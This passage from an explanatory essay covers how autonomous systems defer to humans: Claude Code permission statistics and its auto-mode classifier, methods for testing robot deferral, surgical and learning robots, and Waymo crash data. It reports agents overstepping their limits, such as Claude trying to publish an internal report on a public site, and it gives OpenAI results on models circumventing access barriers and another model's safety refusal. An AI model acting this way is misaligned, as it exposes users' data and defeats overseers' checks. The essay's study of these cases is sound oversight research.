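Experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around 10 times. (A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a user's message and stopping.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed. Watching suits a long task that is slowly going wrong, but a command that deletes a folder finishes in a fraction of a second, before anyone can interrupt it.

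Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and on the most complex tasks it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest. Anthropic examined 500,000 completed turns for the reasons it stopped:

| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
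| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% |

Most of these stops advance the work, and only about one in nine is a request for permission. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Claude also classified the stops, which is another reason to treat the percentages as approximate.

In a separate sample of about a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. Asking before only these actions would interrupt people far less than asking before every action.

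### Why approval of every step becomes routine

Anthropic later stopped requiring approval of each action by default for most individual and team subscribers, and explained why in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users approved 97% of requests to run a command or take another action. That alone doesn't show that users were careless, since careful users would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were fine. The figure is more informative when compared with plans, because users rejected 39% of those Claude proposed. A plan describes what the agent intends to do in terms the user can judge, and it arrives once, while requests to run a command can come dozens of times a day.

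Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. This fits the older finding that people respond less to alarms that are usually false. The testers were working in a practice environment with nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than a programmer on a real project.

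By June 2026, many Claude Code users had decided to stop reading its permission requests. About half of those who ran it from the command line had written a rule that approved some commands in advance, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

In the new default, called auto mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It has the same role as the Blocker in the Atari experiments. The classifier stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and did equally well late in a session. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved and allowed 6 that the testers caught. If it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

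Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, serious harm the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose the mode themselves, perhaps according to the task. Anthropic was also defending a change to its own product. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant requests for approval don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

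### Actions that the agent does not know it should ask about

A person can refuse an action only if the agent asks her about it first. In a 2026 case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A classifier blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

The uncertainty signals for the robot arm might not have caught this, because the agent could have been quite sure that the public upload would work, and it probably would have. The agent had permission to put the report in one place and acted as if it could put it anywhere. OpenAI similarly attributes most misaligned behaviour in programming tasks to overeagerness and to "interpreting user instructions too permissively".

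OpenAI tested whether agents would respect a barrier, such as a refusal of access, when that was the right response. Each run started just after the agent had met the barrier. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations had low stakes, and OpenAI switched off the safeguards that would normally surround the model. In another test, a second model had just refused the agent's command as unsafe. Sol tried to get past the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command, while Astra never did.

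If a classifier blocks an action and lets the agent continue, the agent will look for another route to its goal. That route may be safer, or it may be one that the classifier doesn't recognise, as when the Road Runner program let its character die in a corner of the screen. It is therefore sensible to decide in advance which kinds of action need a person, however confident the agent is. In Anthropic's auto mode, the classifier is designed never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants this done has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

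## Testing whether deferral reduces incidents

Suppose an engineer has written a rule for when the robot arm should ask for help and wants to know whether it prevents falls. She lets the arm push a foam block 1,000 times without help, and the block falls 40 times. She then repeats the 1,000 attempts from the same starting positions with the rule switched on. The arm asks for help in 200 attempts, and a person finishes each of those.

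| Measure | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Incident rate | All falls, whoever had control, per attempt | 10 in 1,000 (9 under the arm's control, 1 under the person's) |
| Missed dangers | Attempts that needed a request but had none, as a share of all that needed one | 9 of 40 |
| Needless requests | Requests in attempts that the arm would have finished safely | 169 of 200 |
| Interruption rate | Requests per attempt | 1 in 5 |
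| Total human time | Answering, watching, resetting and labelling | 230 minutes, for 200 one-minute answers and 10 three-minute resets |

The incident rate has to include glasses that fall while a human is in control. Otherwise, the arm could lower its rate by handing control to the human when a glass is already tipping.

Needless requests are easy to misreport. Here they make up 85% of all requests, but they interrupted only 18% of the 960 attempts that would have gone well. Robotics papers often give the second figure, the *false-positive rate*, which looks much better when danger is rare. Both figures depend on knowing what the arm would have done without help. The engineer knows this only because she also ran the arm from the same starting positions without the rule, and even then chance can change an attempt's outcome.

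### Incidents plotted against interruptions

A robot arm that asks for help before every push can succeed every time, because the person is doing the task. Success rates with help therefore have to be reported with the amount of help given. For example, ThriftyDAgger and human-gated training both succeeded in 20 out of 20 attempts with help, although their policies performed differently without it.

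Comparing two methods at one setting each can also mislead. Suppose that with a rival method there are 8 falls per 1,000 attempts and the arm asks in 40% of them. That is fewer falls than with the engineer's rule, but twice as many interruptions. If she lowers her threshold until the arm asks in 50% of attempts and then counts 6 falls, her rule would probably have about 7 falls at 40%, slightly fewer than the rival. Testing several thresholds gives a curve of incidents against interruptions, and the better method has the lower curve in the range of interruptions that the operators can accept. She should choose the final threshold on separate attempts, because otherwise she may pick one that did well only by chance.

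The left end of the curve shows the policy acting alone, with no requests, and the right end shows the person acting alone. If the software chose at random which attempts the person takes over, the results would lie on a straight line between these ends. A signal for when to ask is useful only if its curve lies below that line.

### A fair comparison

A complete test needs four conditions, with the same starting positions in each. If the person drops the block 5 times in 1,000 attempts when she does the whole task, the results might be:

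| Condition | Falls in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| Policy alone | 40 |
| Policy with deferral, which asks in 200 attempts | 10 |
| Policy with help in 200 attempts chosen at random | 33 |
| Person alone | 5 |

Deferral prevents 30 falls compared with the policy alone. But help at random times prevents 7, because the person is better at the task. The other 23 are due to asking at the right time. Without the random condition, a poor signal that triggers requests very often could look like a good one. The random help also has to start at similar points in the attempt and last as long, or the comparison will mix the effect of timing with the effect of the amount of help.

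Comparing deferral with the person alone shows how many more incidents result from saving human labour, here 5 extra falls per 1,000 attempts. The person can also perform worse than the robot, since controlling a robot remotely is difficult. *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023) cites earlier studies in which robots that drove themselves had fewer collisions than robots under pure remote control. In such a task, deferring more often could increase incidents.

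The same paper found signs that operators improve with practice, so the order of the conditions should be random. It also measured workload with the NASA-TLX questionnaire, because hours of work do not show how tiring the work is. Operators reported an average workload of 31 when only they could switch the robot's autonomy on and off, and 37.5 when the software could too. The difference was not statistically significant.

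Testing a demonstration start requires a separate comparison, because it mainly affects incidents during training. The engineer can train the arm with and without demonstrations, and with and without deferral. Suppose the block falls this many times during training:

| | No deferral | Deferral |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained start | 400 | 80 |
| Demonstration start | 100 | 50 |

Demonstrations alone cut the falls to a quarter, and deferral alone cuts them to a fifth. If each worked equally well with or without the other, the two together would leave 20 falls. The actual number is 50, so the two measures prevent some of the same falls. This is plausible because demonstrations keep the arm out of some states where it would have asked for help.

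The incident count should include falls that happen while people record the demonstrations. These made up most of the remaining falls in the apple-collecting experiment by Rahtz and colleagues. The methods being compared should also use equal amounts of human time, since ten hours spent on demonstrations could have been spent answering requests. The engineer also has to repeat the full training run several times, because all the attempts in one run come from the same developing policy. As a result, 5 runs of 1,000 attempts are much weaker evidence than 5,000 independent attempts.

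### How many attempts are enough

If the true failure rate is $p$ and attempts are independent, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n} \text{ for large } n$$

For 20 successes in 20 attempts, $p$ is about 14%, so a policy that breaks a glass in one of every seven attempts could still get a perfect score in a test of this size.

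To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the engineer needs about 30,000 attempts without an incident. At two minutes per attempt, this takes 1,000 hours, or about six weeks without a break. If one incident occurs, she needs about 47,000 attempts in total for the same claim.

Comparing two conditions takes still more attempts. For rare incidents with rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires roughly

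$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,(p_1+p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

attempts in each condition. In the foam-block example, this is about 440 for the policy with and without deferral, 640 for deferral against random help, and 4,700 for deferral against the person alone. If deferral halved an incident rate of 2 in 10,000, detecting the improvement would take about 235,000 attempts in each condition.

Starting attempts in dangerous states makes the test shorter. Suppose the glass gets within 2 cm of the edge in 1 attempt out of 100 and never falls in the others. If the engineer starts 300 attempts with the glass that close to the edge and it never falls, the failure rate in those states is at most about 1%, and the overall rate is at most about 1 in 10,000. She would need about 30,000 ordinary attempts to establish the same limit. But the calculation fails if real approaches to the edge differ from the staged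 ones, or if the glass can fall in a way she did not think of.

### A surgical robot that asks for help

In *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025) tested deferral with real human interventions on a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot. The robot had to pull a piece of animal tissue into a given shape. They had trained its policy only in simulation, on a soft box.

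The signal came from an ensemble of five networks. The ensemble's variance alone hardly distinguished attempts that would succeed from those that would fail. The change in variance after the first movement distinguished them much better, because the variance usually fell further in successful attempts. The researchers set thresholds for this change using 30 attempts on chicken, then kept them fixed for 20 new attempts on chicken and 20 on beef. When the robot asked for help, a person finished the task by remote control.

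The robot could ask for help based on how much the networks disagreed about position, about rotation, or about either. The last column estimates how many failures would have remained if the robot had made the same number of requests at random and the person had always succeeded.

| Signal | Requests in 40 attempts | Needless requests | Remaining failures | Expected failures with random help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
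| None (policy alone) | 0 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Position | 23 | 4 | 2 | about 9 |
| Rotation | 27 | 8 | 2 | about 7 |
| Either | 29 | 9 | 1 | about 6 |

With the position signal, failures fell from 52.5% to 5%. Random help would probably have achieved more than half of this reduction, because the robot asked in more than half of the attempts, but the timing of its requests still helped considerably. The rotation signal was worse here, with as many failures and more requests.

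Thompson and colleagues point out that a needless request can cause a failure elsewhere by distracting the surgeon from another patient. The combined signal prevents one more failure than the position signal but makes five more needless requests, so it is the better choice unless a needless request has more than a 1 in 5 chance of causing such a failure.

With 2 failures in 40 attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as about 15%. The benefit of deferral also depends on how many difficult cases the test contains. In earlier trials, the policy succeeded in all 20 attempts on familiar cases but in only 1 of 15 on unfamiliar ones, such as tissue held at a bad point. If only 1 case in 100 would otherwise fail, the position signal, given its error rates, would trigger about 210 needless requests for every 9 failures prevented.

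The researchers also tried the thresholds on a task for two robotic hands, one of which a person always controlled. All 10 attempts succeeded. The position signal triggered a request for help in 7 of them, although only 1 needed it, while the rotation signal triggered a request only in that one. The position signal therefore did worse on this task, although it had done better on the first. These tests counted an attempt as a failure if the tissue ended up in the wrong shape, so they do not measure how often the robot would injure a patient. The study also did not include a condition in which the person did every task alone.

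### Success and workload over several rounds

It takes repeated tests to show whether a robot needs less help as it learns. In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) tracked how much help a robot needed over three rounds of deployment and retraining. Their system, Sirius, is human-gated, with one operator. The robot inserted gears and packed coffee pods in the real world, and did a nut-assembly task and hung up a tool in simulation. Training began with 30 to 80 demonstrations per task.

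After each round, the policy learns from all the data by weighted behaviour cloning. The operator's interventions receive half of the total weight. The robot's 15 actions before each intervention (about two seconds) receive no weight, because they probably contain the mistake the operator reacted to.

The robot succeeded every time with the operator's help. She was watching to ensure this, so Liu and colleagues separately measured how often the policy succeeded without help. After three rounds, Sirius had the highest success rate on all four tasks. The researchers report that it outperformed earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on the physical robot, where they trained each method once and tested it in 32 attempts.

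The share of steps under the operator's control fell over the rounds, and fell further than with an earlier method that gives less weight to the original demonstrations. In the nut task, the operator also intervened less often and for shorter periods.

Each completed task needed less steering from her, but her total working time did not necessarily fall, because she still had to watch the whole task. A round ended when she had controlled the robot for a third as many steps as the demonstrations contained. If that was 1,000 steps, an early round in which she controlled 20% of the steps would last 5,000 steps, and a later one in which she controlled 5% would last 20,000. She would steer the same amount in both but watch for four times as long in the later one.

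Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *ARMADA*, tried to remove the need for a person to watch the robot. Their detector compares camera images from the current attempt with those from the demonstrations, and calls an operator if the attempt differs too much from all of them. They tested it on four real tasks, including folding a towel and hanging up a mug, with 50 demonstrations per task and 30 test attempts per round.

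After two rounds of retraining, ARMADA's success rate had risen by an average of 25.9 percentage points, more than four times the gain with Sirius. Its intervention rate had fallen by 23.3 points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. But ARMADA started with more interventions, partly because it moves the robot back to an earlier position while a person restores the scene. So the larger fall doesn't prove that it needed less help by the end.

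The detector caught 98% of failures at pouring marbles and 78% at hanging the mug. It gave false warnings in about 9% of successful attempts at pouring and about 18% at hanging. Yu and colleagues counted a failure as detected if the warning came at any time during the attempt, even after the mug had fallen. They note that the detector reacts only once an attempt has gone off course. If the mug contained acid, the test should count only warnings that leave the operator enough time to prevent the fall.

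### Robotaxi crashes compared with human driving

Robotaxis have driven far enough for researchers to measure rare incidents. The most useful independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit research institute funded by American car insurers. It compares Waymo's driverless vehicles with human drivers in the same four cities between 2021 and 2024. Because robotaxi companies must report even minor contact, it includes only crashes that a person would typically report to the police.

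Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, according to Carrier Management (2026). The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower. Chance alone cannot explain the difference, since a count of 64 is compatible with a true rate between about 1.0 and 1.6 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

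Someone has to judge which crashes a person would have reported. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to sort the crash descriptions by written rules. The model classed 26.8% as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% in the IIHS study. If Waymo's driverless count rose in the same proportion, its rate would still be about 61% below the human rate.

Waymo's own figures cover more driving, with 271.3 million miles completed without a human driver by June 2026. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that the company calculates its vehicles had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries. The comparison adjusts for where the vehicles drive and excludes motorways, but according to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*, it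 can't account for every difference, such as the time of day. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, Waymo also raises the human injury figures by 32% to allow for crashes not reported to the police. If the 82% figure includes this correction, removing it would still leave a reduction of about 76%.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison of insurance claims covering 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern driver-assistance systems. This is some evidence against critics' objection that comparisons with the human fleet, which includes old cars and distracted drivers, may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking.

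Empty vehicles are a more serious problem for the injury figures. Jang found that 52% of driverless vehicles in the federal crash reports had no passengers, and so nobody inside to be hurt. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those with driverless vehicles caused an injury, compared with 66% of those with human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless vehicles raised the 28% to 44%, closing about 42% of the gap. This concerns how severe crashes are once they happen, so it does not weaken the finding that Waymo has fewer crashes that a person would report.

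### Why crash data do not isolate remote assistance

These studies compare cars driven by a policy that can ask for help with ordinary cars driven by other people. Of the conditions in the foam-block test, they include deferral and a rough version of the person alone, but not the policy alone or random help. The policy's cars also have different sensors, and software is never drunk or tired. Any of these differences could explain the lower crash rate.

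If Waymo's vehicles would have had 2.5 crashes per million miles without remote assistance, then their operators prevented about half of the crashes. If the rate without assistance would have been 1.0, then wrong answers and delays caused more crashes than the operators prevented. Both cases are compatible with the measured rate of 1.28 and with a large advantage over human drivers.

The federal reports include a field for the type of driver or operator, but companies fill it in differently. Jang found that Waymo enters "none" for driverless operation, whereas Cruise, another robotaxi company, entered "remote". A researcher who selects only "none" therefore gets almost only Waymo crashes. Waymo's vehicles can still request human advice, so "none" does not mean that nobody helped. When Cruise entered "remote", a remote operator may have been driving.

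Crash counts also leave out some of the harm that deferral can cause or prevent. The Waymo vehicle that passed a school bus in Austin after a wrong answer hit nobody, so the event doesn't count as a crash. Neither does blocking a street while waiting for an operator.

A company could measure the effect of its operators without sending out unassisted vehicles. Before each answer arrives, the software could record what the vehicle would do if nobody replied. When the answer changes that action, engineers could simulate both versions and count the collisions and traffic violations in each. They could also send a random sample of requests to a second operator, while the vehicle waits safely, to estimate how often the first one is wrong. Publishing these results with the number of requests per mile would give outsiders one data point on how incidents vary with the frequency of interruptions, although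 the simulated outcomes would be only as reliable as the simulator.
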